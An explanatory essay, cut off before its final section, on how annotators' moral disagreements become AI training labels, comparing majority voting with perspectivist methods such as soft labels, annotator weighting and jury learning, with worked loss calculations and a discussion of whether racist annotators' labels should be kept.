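# Perspectivist annotation and jury learning for morally contested training data

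## How people's moral judgments become training labels

Perspectivist annotation is a way of building AI training data that keeps the different answers people give to the same question. Developers more commonly merge those answers into one. Jury learning uses this kind of data and lets whoever deploys a model choose whose answers decide its verdicts. Both address questions on which careful people disagree, such as whether a comment is hateful or an act is morally wrong.

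An AI system usually learns to answer moral questions from examples that people have judged. A filter for abusive comments, for example, learns from comments that people marked as abusive or harmless. Developers also use people's judgments to reward a chatbot for good replies during training and to test it afterwards, as Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*.

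### From several answers to one label

An annotator labels the examples a model learns from. A developer writes instructions and recruits annotators, often through a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The developer pays them to read short texts and pick an answer from a fixed list, but seldom tells them much about where a text came from or what the labels are for. A dataset's pool is all the annotators whose labels it contains.

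Any one annotator may misread a text or click carelessly, so developers usually collect several answers per text and combine them. They take a majority vote when there are two possible answers, and often take the average when the answers are ratings on a scale. The result is the aggregated label, which practitioners also call the "gold label" or "ground truth". *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) says that most datasets for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) are made this way. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) explains that this method assumes each item has one correct label, which annotators identify imperfectly. That assumption is sensible when the question is whether a photograph contains a cat.

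Developers have built moral datasets in much the same way. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 scenarios. The team paid crowdworkers to write short scenarios, had other workers relabel them, and discarded those with low agreement. Longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person telling a story was in the wrong, and the team kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. This filtering suits their aim of recording widely shared judgments, but it means that a model trained on ETHICS sees very few contested items, which are examples that careful annotators judge differently. When the team tested three models of the time on about 1,000 scenarios that had divided Reddit's voters, the models' confidence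 poorly predicted which scenarios were contentious.

A year later Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, pooled 1.7 million crowdworker judgments from existing datasets, including part of ETHICS, to train Delphi, a model that answers moral questions in ordinary language. According to Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, the team graded Delphi's answers by asking three crowdworkers whether each one was plausible and taking the simple majority vote. Talat and colleagues objected to the whole project, arguing that people work out ethics through debate and dissent, and that an average of existing opinions cannot replace that process. They also argued that a model's moral verdicts are prescriptive even if its makers meant only to describe people's opinions.

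Majority voting is still the usual practice. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three annotators relabel each of 500 ETHICS items, then compared language models with the majority answer. They call that answer a "pragmatic comparison point" and deny that it is moral truth. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) also treat the majority vote as standard. They add that, increasingly, a model proposes the label and a person only checks it. People tend to confirm a plausible suggestion, so some disagreement disappears before anyone counts votes.

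### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer asks twelve annotators to mark the statement "A doctor may help a terminally ill patient who asks to die" as "acceptable" or "wrong". The developer also asks the annotators whether religion is important to them.

| | Acceptable | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion not important | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Religion important | 1 | 3 | 4 |
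| All annotators | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The vote is 7 to 5, and the aggregated label is "acceptable".

Real opinion divides along similar lines. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 34% of US adults consider it morally acceptable for patients to end their lives with a doctor's help, 29% say it is not a moral issue, and 35% call it morally wrong. Gallup found that 67% of Americans who seldom or never attend religious services regard doctor-assisted suicide as morally acceptable, against 29% of those who attend weekly. This gap of 38 percentage points is in the same direction as the 50-point gap in the invented pool but narrower, and it is based on attendance rather than the importance of religion.

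The aggregated label omits two facts about how these twelve people voted. It doesn't show how evenly they split, since votes of 7 to 5 and 12 to 0 produce the same label. It also doesn't show who voted each way. Even a note that five annotators dissented would not reveal that they included most of the annotators who consider religion important.

The second loss matters because the result depends on who is in the pool. Suppose the group sizes were reversed, so that eight annotators considered religion important and four did not, and each group divided in the same proportions as before. Two of the eight and three of the four would have answered "acceptable". The vote would have been 7 to 5 for "wrong", although nobody's reasons or convictions had changed. Real pools are also unbalanced. Fleisig and colleagues point out that American workers on Mechanical Turk are younger and more often white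 than the country's population, and cite earlier research in which aggregated labels agreed most closely with white annotators' answers.

Oesterling and colleagues looked for the same kind of loss in 350 chatbot conversations that people from several demographic groups had labelled as safe or unsafe. For each group, they fitted a small set of readable rules to the group's majority answers and compared them with rules fitted to the overall majority. One example is the rule that a reply is unsafe if the user states a falsehood and the model kindly changes the subject. Most groups had rules of their own that picked out conversations the group judged unsafe but the overall majority judged safe. A model trained on the majority labels would never learn that these people saw harm there. The rules can only push a verdict towards "unsafe", so the method cannot detect a group that was more permissive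 than the majority. Some of the individual disagreement in these data came from annotators who had misunderstood the task, so discarding it loses no moral view.

### How the majority prevails in training

A classifier is a model that sorts texts into fixed categories. For each text it computes a probability, which in the example is the probability *q* that the right answer is "acceptable". A formula called the loss measures how far the model's output is from the label. A common loss is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label in the data. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings over many examples to lower the loss, and the developer then applies the finished model to unlabelled texts.

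An aggregated label keeps only the majority's answer, which here is "acceptable". The loss is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gives to "acceptable", and it is lowest at *q* = 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty on an item that divided the pool almost in half, and the five "wrong" answers have no influence on the model.

Training an ordinary classifier on all twelve labels, without taking a vote first, still favors the most common opinion if the loss simply counts mistakes. The classifier receives only the text, with nothing to indicate which annotator gave each label, so it must give the same output all twelve times the sentence appears. Seven of the labels are "acceptable" and five are "wrong", so predicting "acceptable" every time produces five errors, compared with seven for "wrong".

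The log loss behaves a little differently. Averaged over the twelve labels it is

−(7 log *q* + 5 log(1 − *q*)) / 12,

which is lowest at *q* = 7/12, or about 0.58. So the split does survive, as a probability, and this is part of the case for keeping the separate labels. Cheng and colleagues show in a theoretical model that unaggregated labels can make it easier to train a classifier whose probabilities match real frequencies, provided the method fits the way the labels actually arose. A system that has to act cannot stop at a probability, however. It must remove a comment or leave it up. The usual cut-off is one half, and 0.58 lies on the majority's side of it, as would 0.51.

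*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) identifies both routes, the vote that makes the label and the loss that rewards accuracy about the largest group. In the second route, the classifier lacks information about the annotators. If it also received each annotator's answer to the question about religion, it could predict "acceptable" for the eight and "wrong" for the four. It would then be mistaken about three annotators instead of five.

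### Scoring a classifier against individual people

Developers normally test a classifier against aggregated labels too, so the score also leaves out the dissenters. In the invented example, a model that answers "acceptable" gets full marks, although five of the twelve annotators would reject its answer. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured how much difference this makes in practice.

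Their main case was a public dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit, of 1.8 million online comments. Between four and ten annotators had marked each comment as toxic or not. The best published model scored 0.95 on ROC AUC, which made the problem look nearly solved. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

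Comparing the classifier with every individual label would have understated its performance, because some labels are slips. Gordon and colleagues therefore estimated how often annotators depart from their own usual answer, using about 100,000 cases in the dataset where the same person had labelled the same comment again. If each answer is a slip with probability *p*, independently of the other, two answers by one person differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so *p* can be calculated from how often people contradicted themselves. Among comments on which 55 to 60% of annotators agreed, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which puts *p* at about 18%. The team reduced the minority's share of the labels accordingly, drew ten labels for each comment from the corrected shares, and scored the classifier against those.

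An imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's answer would score a perfect 1 against aggregated labels, but it scored 0.73 on this test. A real model, built on a popular design from a public competition for this dataset, fell from 0.97 to 0.73. Later papers report this result as a drop from 0.95 to 0.73. The method of estimating slips affects the imaginary classifier's score. A second method gave 0.81, and making no correction gave 0.70. The same procedure changed scores far less on tasks with little real disagreement. Always giving the majority's answer was still 91% accurate for recognising objects in small images and 99.7% for telling apart the senses of a word.

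Most of the gap came from disagreement among annotators, not from the weakness of the now outdated 2021 classifiers, so a more capable model that gives everyone the same verdict runs into it too. Gordon and colleagues go slightly too far in treating 0.73 as the highest score any classifier could reach. ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks comments, and a model that ranked them by the share of people who find them toxic could do somewhat better. For accuracy, where each comment gets one verdict, the majority's answer is the best available, and it counts as an error for everyone who disagrees with it.

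### Three ways to keep the disagreement

Perspectivism is the view that differences between annotators' labels are information to keep in data, training and evaluation. Three methods put this into practice. A soft label records the share of annotators who gave each answer, so the statement about assisted dying would be labeled 7/12 "acceptable" and 5/12 "wrong". An annotator model predicts how a particular annotator would label a new item. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines the predicted answers of a chosen set of annotators, the jury, into one verdict. The deployer decides which people or groups get seats on the jury, and how many.

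With these twelve annotators, a deployer could expect the verdict "wrong" after giving most of the jury seats to people for whom religion is important, and "acceptable" after giving most of them to the others. Both juries might still decide by majority vote, so it is an open question whether such methods avoid majority rule or only let someone choose which majority rules. Configuring the jury gives a deployer the power to settle which moral judgment a system acts on, but it is much less clear what would give a deployer the moral authority, or standing, to do so.

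## What moral disagreement between annotators means, and how much of it to keep

In the invented example, twelve annotators split 7 to 5 over assisted dying. Whether a developer should keep that split depends on what caused it. If the five dissenters misread the sentence, their labels don't reflect their moral views. If they understood it and believe that a doctor must never help a patient die, using the majority vote removes their moral view from the labels.

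### Weak and strong perspectivism

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists gather as many annotators and answers per item as they can, because they consider a single person's answer too limited or too prone to error. They may still merge the answers afterwards. Basile and colleagues even count as weak perspectivism a meeting where experts air their views and someone then sums them up in a single position. Strong perspectivists keep all the answers and use them to train or test a model.

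*Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 37 papers, defines the terms slightly differently. Weak perspectivism means collecting and analysing the separate labels, and strong perspectivism means using them in training, testing or both. By the 2021 definition, a developer who questions all twelve annotators, takes a vote and releases only the label "acceptable" is a weak perspectivist, even though the released data omit the five dissenting labels. That fits badly with the conference version of the 2021 paper (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023), which describes perspectivism as an approach that counters the removal of disagreement. The weak version does this only if researchers also publish the separate labels, as Frenda and colleagues urge them to.

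The simplest strongly perspectivist method is to train on every answer separately, as in the log-loss example that settled at 7/12. Researchers can also be strong perspectivists in training but not in testing. The computational linguist Barbara Plank observed in a 2022 paper, cited by Fleisig and colleagues, that most perspectivist work still scored models against aggregated labels.

### Four causes of a split label

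In a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, trace disagreement to the text, the task and the annotator. They also separate random variation from systematic variation, because a model can learn only what is systematic. For moral data, four causes matter most:

- Carelessness. An annotator who opposes assisted dying hurries through a batch of statements and clicks "acceptable" by mistake.
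- An ambiguous item. One annotator takes "help" to mean prescribing a lethal drug. Another takes it to mean keeping the patient comfortable while the illness runs its course. They would agree about each act if the sentence said which one it meant.
- A different threshold for the same concept. Two annotators both think that praising a gift you dislike is a tiny fault. One marks every fault "wrong", and the other saves that word for serious ones.
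- A different moral view. One annotator thinks that a dying person's own decision settles the matter. Another thinks that nobody may deliberately end an innocent life.

A developer can throw out careless answers and rewrite ambiguous sentences. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes between noise, which comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and signal, which appears when people have to draw on their own beliefs. An annotator's threshold for calling a comment hateful is harder to classify. She may set it high because she values free speech, in which case it is part of her moral view.

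### Telling the causes apart

One way to check for carelessness is to compare a person's repeated answers to the same item, as Gordon and colleagues did. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 200 items, 50 for each of four tasks, and label them again two weeks later. They chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed strongly. On average, people repeated their answer 74% of the time. Individual rates ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few bad workers do not explain the inconsistency.

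In the task closest to a moral one, judging whether a text was offensive, people agreed with their own earlier answer 74% of the time and with another person's answer 68% of the time. If slips were the only cause of disagreement, and everyone slipped equally often, these figures would be the same. The six-point gap is therefore a rough sign of lasting differences between people. It is not large, though 16 people and 50 texts are too few to establish its size.

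Abercrombie and colleagues also proposed a way to sort items. If annotators disagree with one another but each gives the same answer when asked again, the item is probably a matter of perspective. If individuals also change their own answers, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling is poor. Their own test did not support this. Two researchers marked items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their marks were not significantly related to the measured agreement. The two also agreed poorly with each other, so the problem may be the marks as much as the proposal. Changing an answer is also compatible with serious moral thought. Someone who is torn over assisted dying might answer differently two weeks later and have been careful both times.

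Asking annotators for their reasons can catch a misreading that they would repeat if they labelled the same sentence again. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each reason made sense, without being shown who wrote it. The team counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

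This removed 129 of the 878 labels. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average sentence pair still had 1.5 different labels, down from about 1.8, so error explained only part of the disagreement. When the team instead kept only labels whose reasons satisfied at least two of the other three annotators, agreement reached 0.69. That stricter test would be a mistake for moral data, because people may reject a reason when they hold a different moral view, and voting on reasons would let the majority decide again.

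Asking annotators for their reasons also reveals differences between those who chose the same label. In about 13% of the dataset behind *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators gave the same label but had understood the text differently. Moral labels can hide similar differences. Suppose two annotators mark assisted dying as "wrong", one because he thinks life is sacred and the other because she fears that hospitals will pressure disabled patients. Stricter safeguards might change her answer but not his. Recording their age or religion would not reliably capture this difference. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) makes a related criticism that datasets tend to store an annotator's standpoint as a fixed attribute and seldom ask how it shaped a particular judgment.

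Control items are another check on attention. Their answers are ones the developer considers beyond reasonable dispute, so annotators who miss several are probably not reading. Fleisig and colleagues recommend them to maintain quality without penalising dissent. In a moral dataset, though, a control item has to test attention rather than morality, for example by instructing annotators to select "wrong" for this item. An annotator who answers unexpectedly to "It is acceptable to torture a prisoner for information" may have read it with care, so that statement would not work as a control item.

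None of these checks shows whether annotators hold different moral views or only have different thresholds for calling an act wrong. To find out, a developer has to compare their labels across many items. Suppose Ana marks more acts "wrong" than Ben does. If they rank the acts in the same order and Ana only has a lower threshold, she will also condemn every act that Ben marks wrong. But if Ben condemns eating meat and accepts assisted dying, while Ana does the reverse, a difference in threshold can't explain both disagreements.

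*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) makes this comparison statistically by dividing the variation in labels into the difficulty of items, the steady tendencies of individual annotators, and patterns of agreement between particular pairs of annotators. A steady tendency to answer "wrong" suggests a low threshold for using that label, while consistently siding with some annotators against others suggests a shared view. In the paper's case study, disagreement came mainly from steady tendencies and patterns between pairs rather than from difficult items.

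### Asking for an opinion or for the application of a rule

How much people disagree also depends on what the developer asks them. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) contrasts descriptive with prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, people give their own opinions, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a rule someone else wrote, whether or not they agree with it.

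The team tested the contrast on 200 Twitter posts with three groups of 20 annotators. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Its agreement was 0.20 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second group received detailed guidelines and decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Its agreement was 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition, and its agreement was 0.15. The posts that divided the third group did not differ systematically from those that divided the first.

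People who receive only a brief definition seem to fall back on their own views. The figure of 0.78 shows that annotators can apply a detailed rule consistently, but not that they agree with the rule or that it is a good one.

A moral dataset has to state which kind of annotation produced it, because the same labels mean different things under each kind. If the twelve annotators were giving their own opinions of assisted dying, the five "wrong" labels record what those five people think. If they were applying a medical association's code of conduct, at least some of the labels are mistakes, or the code is unclear. Someone who downloads the labels without the question cannot tell which task the annotators were doing. Small changes in the question's wording can also affect the labels. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke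 a dress code than to say that it had the features the code ruled out. They suggest that annotators were thinking about the consequences for the wearer.

Frenda and colleagues place perspectivism on the descriptive side, but that does not make prescriptive annotation inferior. A platform that enforces a content policy needs labels that follow the policy, and Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines let people read and challenge the chosen belief. A majority vote over annotators' personal opinions also settles on one belief, but does not require anyone to write it down.

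### The argument for keeping disagreement

For moral data, the case for perspectivism comes down to a short argument:

1. Annotators still disagree after they have understood the item.
2. No procedure shows which of them is right.
3. So nobody should impose a single label.

The first premise is true of some items and false of others. Americans have argued over assisted dying for decades, and misreading can hardly explain the religious divide that Gallup found. But Munir and colleagues cite research on conflict zones in which disagreement over hate speech reached 71%. They say that local experts, who know context that a label leaves out, can resolve it through discussion, so this disagreement comes at least partly from not understanding the posts. Their review also gives a reason to distrust agreement, since some annotators suppress their own judgment and guess what the client wants for fear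 of not being paid.

As for the second premise, experts disagree about many questions that have answers. Basile and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.25 for doctors grading slides of ovarian cancer. Nobody concludes that the nature of a tumour depends on who grades it, and the later course of the disease can show who judged better. Moral questions have no such test that all sides accept, but argument can still have some effect. For example, whether legal assisted dying leads to pressure on disabled patients is partly a factual question, and evidence on it could change some people's minds. A safer version of the premise is that nothing a developer can do with a batch of labels will show which moral view is right.

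Xu and Jurgens trace many statistical methods for estimating annotators' reliability to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which assumes that each item has one hidden correct label. The method starts with a guess at the correct labels, such as the majority's answers, and estimates how often each annotator departs from them. It then gives more weight to annotators with fewer apparent errors, revises the guess and repeats until the results settle. This works well for tasks such as spotting cats. But if four of twelve annotators share a minority moral view, the method will tend to rate them as unreliable and discount their answers. The error rates follow from the assumption of a single correct label, so they cannot be evidence for it. Munir and colleagues call this the "noisy sensor" fallacy.

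Their broader claim, that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white and male perspective, should be read with more caution. They searched 30,897 papers for terms that included "epistemic justice" and variants of "perspectivism", so the 346 papers they kept probably lean towards critics of aggregation. They also grouped the papers by theme and did not estimate the size of the effect. Xu and Jurgens report more mixed results, with demographic traits helping to explain disagreement in socially charged tasks such as judging toxicity but often explaining little in other tasks.

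Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that nobody may impose an answer on people without first showing that it is right. Governments often act against that principle. A legislature that permits assisted dying imposes one answer on a divided public, and it can do so fairly without proving the losing side wrong. Fleisig and colleagues cite Edenberg and Wood (2023), who similarly note that free societies find fair terms of cooperation even though people continue to disagree. The premises do support the narrower conclusion that developers should not record one side's answer as the truth, even if the finished system must act on one answer.

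### Slavery and the reply from humility

A contested moral question can satisfy both premises of the argument and still have a right answer. In 1837 John C. Calhoun told the US Senate that slavery was a positive good, while abolitionists condemned it as a sin. Both sides understood the question, and no procedure that both accepted would have settled it, but Calhoun was still wrong. Labels from his supporters would not have made slavery a matter of perspective.

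Perspectivists can accept all of this. They need only be humble about who has the right answer, and they can still think there is one. If twelve white South Carolinians, one of them an abolitionist, had labeled slavery in 1837, the aggregated label would have been "acceptable" and the abolitionist's answer would have disappeared as noise. Separate labels would have preserved the correct answer for later readers and made it easier to see the dataset as a record of one place and time. Munir and colleagues warn of a "snapshot fallacy", in which people treat old labels as permanent facts even though social norms have changed.

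This reply has limits. Humility gives no reason to prefer the abolitionist's label to the other eleven, so a developer cannot use it to decide which answer to act on. It also would not have helped enslaved people, whom nobody would have recruited as annotators. The right degree of humility depends on the question, since someone who claims today to be as unsure about slavery as about assisted dying has misjudged the arguments. The case for humility is strong where informed people remain divided after hearing the opposing reasons, and much weaker where one side relies on false claims or ignores the people it harms.

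### Whether a racist annotator's label must stay

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 American crowdworkers to rate 15 social media posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts were anti-Black, including one whose writer expressed a dislike of Black doctors. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these five posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). Scores on the scale therefore account for about a third of the variation in the racism ratings. A further study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts of several kinds, found an association in the same direction.

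Annotators like these may pass every check for error. They can read carefully, give the same answer two weeks later and stand by their reasons. In that case, their labels express a moral view, and a developer needs a moral reason to exclude those labels.

The common practice of dropping annotators who often disagree with the rest is no substitute. Fleisig and colleagues point out that an annotator far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. In a mostly white pool, this filter might remove the Black annotators who recognise a coded insult. It will also keep annotators with racist beliefs if enough of them share those beliefs.

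Whether to keep racist annotators' labels depends largely on the purpose of the data. A weak perspectivist studying who finds which posts offensive has good reason to keep them, because deleting them would falsify the results. But a strong perspectivist who trains a comment filter on every label gives racist annotators some influence over the abuse that Black users see. Aggregating the labels does not reliably prevent this either. Sap and colleagues compared their annotators' ratings of anti-Black posts with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. The scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings of people high on the racist-beliefs scale (0.29) than with those of people low on it (0.17), though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

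Fleisig and colleagues argue that every labelling task has bounds on acceptable disagreement and that developers usually leave them unstated. An annotator may reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The bounds are much harder to set for hate speech, and if the developer doesn't set them, the choice of annotators or the quality filter determines them by default. People then find it hard to identify the bounds or object to them, even when they are unfair.

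Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want developers to set open limits on which moral differences they accommodate. Their paper is about how AI systems should behave, but the argument also bears on which labels to delete. They note that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and that majorities in many countries reject homosexuality. They argue that a system that faithfully reproduces each group's prevailing view "gives bias a menu" rather than ending prejudice. They propose minimum requirements that no local opinion can override. A system should be competent, but it must stay within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond these requirements they welcome differences, for example over individualism and collectivism or growth and conservation.

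One could object that whoever sets the floor also makes a moral choice. Kazeev and Phan partly concede this, describing their commitment to external benchmarks as bound to a tradition. But they argue that each part of the floor is judged against something other than popularity: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether authorities apply rules predictably.

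That defence works best for factual claims. If an annotator's label rests on a false belief about Black people, it can be faulted as inaccurate. But an annotator who says that a racist joke does not offend him may be honest, and he has made no factual mistake and broken no law. Lawfulness is an especially weak barrier. Kazeev and Phan report that corporal punishment in the home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and they do not claim that every law is just. Slavery was legal too, and courts could enforce a slave code predictably. To rule out the racist annotator's judgment, the floor would have to include something like the principle that people of every race have equal moral worth. There are excellent reasons to accept that principle, but they are moral ones and do not come from an external benchmark.

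Refusing to set a floor is also a moral choice, because it lets racist judgments count in training like any others. So the reply does not show that floors are illegitimate, but it raises the question of what gives a deployer the authority to set one. Fleisig and colleagues recommend that developers decide on any bounds before labelling begins and document their reasons for discarding data. A developer could publish every label, mark the ones excluded from training and explain why. Annotators and users who disagreed with the floor could then see where it had been set.

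## Soft labels: training on the split of opinion

For the statement about assisted dying, the soft label is (0.583, 0.417), the shares of annotators who answered "acceptable" and "wrong". The aggregated label for the same votes is (1, 0), which practitioners call a hard label. A classifier already outputs a probability for each answer, so a developer can train on soft labels without a new kind of model. The developer only changes the values that the training algorithm compares those probabilities with.

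### The loss and its lowest point

The usual loss for soft labels is cross-entropy, which extends the log loss from one label to a whole split:

H(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *q*(*c*)

Here *c* is a possible answer, *p*(*c*) is the share of annotators who gave it, and *q*(*c*) is the model's probability for it. Σ means the sum over all the answers, and log is the natural logarithm. With a hard label, only the term for the majority's answer is left, and the formula reduces to the log loss.

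| Model's probability for "acceptable" | Loss against the soft label | Loss against the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.583 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.92 | 0.01 |

For example, 1.02 is 0.583 × 0.105 + 0.417 × 2.303, where 0.105 and 2.303 are the negative logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1. The last column shows how strongly training on hard labels favors confident predictions, even though the annotators disagreed.

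For the twelve annotators, the soft-label loss equals the log loss averaged over their separate answers, so it too is lowest at 7/12. As the model's probability of "acceptable", *q*, increases, the loss on each of the seven "acceptable" answers falls at a rate of 1/*q*, and the loss on each of the five "wrong" answers rises at a rate of 1/(1 − *q*). The two effects balance when 7/*q* = 5/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 7/12. At *q* = 0.9, the total rate of fall is about 7.8 and the total rate of rise is 50, so training lowers *q* towards 7/12, the share of annotators who answered "acceptable".

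Cross-entropy also splits into two parts:

H(*p*, *q*) = H(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*)

The first part, H(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*), is the entropy of the soft label. It is zero when the annotators are unanimous and highest when they divide evenly, and the model cannot change it. The second, KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*c*) log(*p*(*c*)/*q*(*c*)), is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's split is from the annotators'. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. In the example the entropy is 0.68, so a prediction of 0.9 has a KL divergence of 0.34.

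Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, use this relation to argue that models should be trained on the split. The reversed divergence, KL(*q*‖*p*), is also zero when the two splits match, so the paper is wrong to say that it would be lowest if the model put all its probability on the most popular answer. The direction matters when a model cannot match the split exactly, because KL(*p*‖*q*) then penalises it heavily for giving almost no probability to an answer that some annotators chose.

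A developer can get the same effect without soft labels by drawing one annotator's answer at random on each pass through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that this gives, on average, the same loss as the soft label.

### What the shares leave out

A model trained on the soft label 0.583 can estimate how many annotators disagree, but not who they are or why. The label would be the same if the five dissenters were devout, if they had misread the sentence, or if all twelve annotators were torn and chose almost at random. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, object to losing information about this last case, where individual annotators are unsure. They asked annotators for probabilities instead of single votes, though only about what small photographs showed.

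A prediction near one half is also ambiguous, as Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) point out in *Scruples*. It can mean that half of people would choose an answer, or that everyone would choose the same answer but the model cannot predict which. Their model instead outputs a positive number for each answer. The ratio of the numbers gives the expected split, and their size gives the model's confidence in that split. Outputs of 70 and 50 mean that opinion almost certainly divides close to 58 to 42. Outputs of 0.7 and 0.5 have the same ratio but leave open the possibility that nearly everyone agrees on one of the answers. In their tests, this model predicted the split about as well as one trained on ordinary soft labels.

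Who disagrees matters even when the overall split is right, because a model that gives one split per text cannot match two groups that divide differently over it. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of texts that men and women had labelled as ironic or not. The two groups called nearly the same share of texts ironic, but their majorities differed on 26% of texts. The model trained on the split was slightly closer to both groups than a calibrated model trained on majority labels, but both models were closer to the men's answers, by the same margin.

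### Small pools and skewed pools

A soft label estimates a population's split of opinion from a sample of annotators. If a share *s* of a large population would answer "acceptable", the share observed among *n* randomly chosen annotators has a typical error of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For *s* = 0.583, that is 0.05 with 100 annotators, 0.22 with five and 0.28 with three. Five annotators can also only produce shares in steps of 0.2. At the same *s*, about 35% of groups of five would have a majority for "wrong", and about 27% of groups of three would be unanimous, which would make their soft label identical to a hard one.

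These numbers of annotators are typical. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, gives the norm as three to five per item. Some of the error cancels out over a whole dataset, because the sampled shares are right on average and the model learns from many similar items. To measure how much, Kohli took 3,113 sentence pairs, for each of which 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. He trained models on soft labels made from smaller random groups and compared them with a model trained on majority labels.

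| Annotators per item | Share of the gain in KL divergence | Share of the gain in tracking disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows whether the model is more uncertain on the items that divided people more. It improves slowly because it depends on the size of the minority, which is hard to estimate from a few votes. The pattern was similar for 990 chatbot conversations labelled as safe or unsafe, where three annotators gave 90% of the first gain and 62% of the second. Kohli used the full pool's answers to decide when to stop training all these models, so a developer who has only three annotators per item should expect somewhat smaller gains. The second gain matters more for contested moral items, and three to five annotators give only part of it.

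Adding annotators reduces random error but doesn't correct a skewed pool, so even a thousand annotators recruited in the wrong proportions would give the wrong share. In the invented example, reversing the sizes of the religious and non-religious groups changed the "acceptable" share from 7/12 to 5/12.

Survey researchers correct for this with weights, and Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to labels in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They divide each group's share of the population by its share of the pool, and repeat the labels of underrepresented groups accordingly. If religion is important to half of the population, the eight annotators for whom it is not important get a weight of 0.75 each, and the other four get 1.5. "Acceptable" then receives 6 × 0.75 + 1 × 1.5 = 6, "wrong" receives 2 × 0.75 + 3 × 1.5 = 6, and the soft label becomes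 an even split.

Eckman and colleagues tested this on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators, half of whom took offence more easily than the other half. When the pool had too few of the easily offended, the model's probabilities drifted away from the population's shares, but its F1 score, a common measure of how well yes-or-no verdicts match the labels, hardly changed. A developer who checks only the verdicts would miss the problem. Repeating the underrepresented group's labels largely fixed it for offensive language. For hate speech, which was rarer, the correction clearly helped only on tweets that divided people. With weighting, a mistake by one of the four religious annotators now counts twice as much as a mistake by one of the eight. Someone also has to decide whether the right population is a platform's users, a country's adults or the people affected by the verdicts.

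### Accuracy and calibration in experiments

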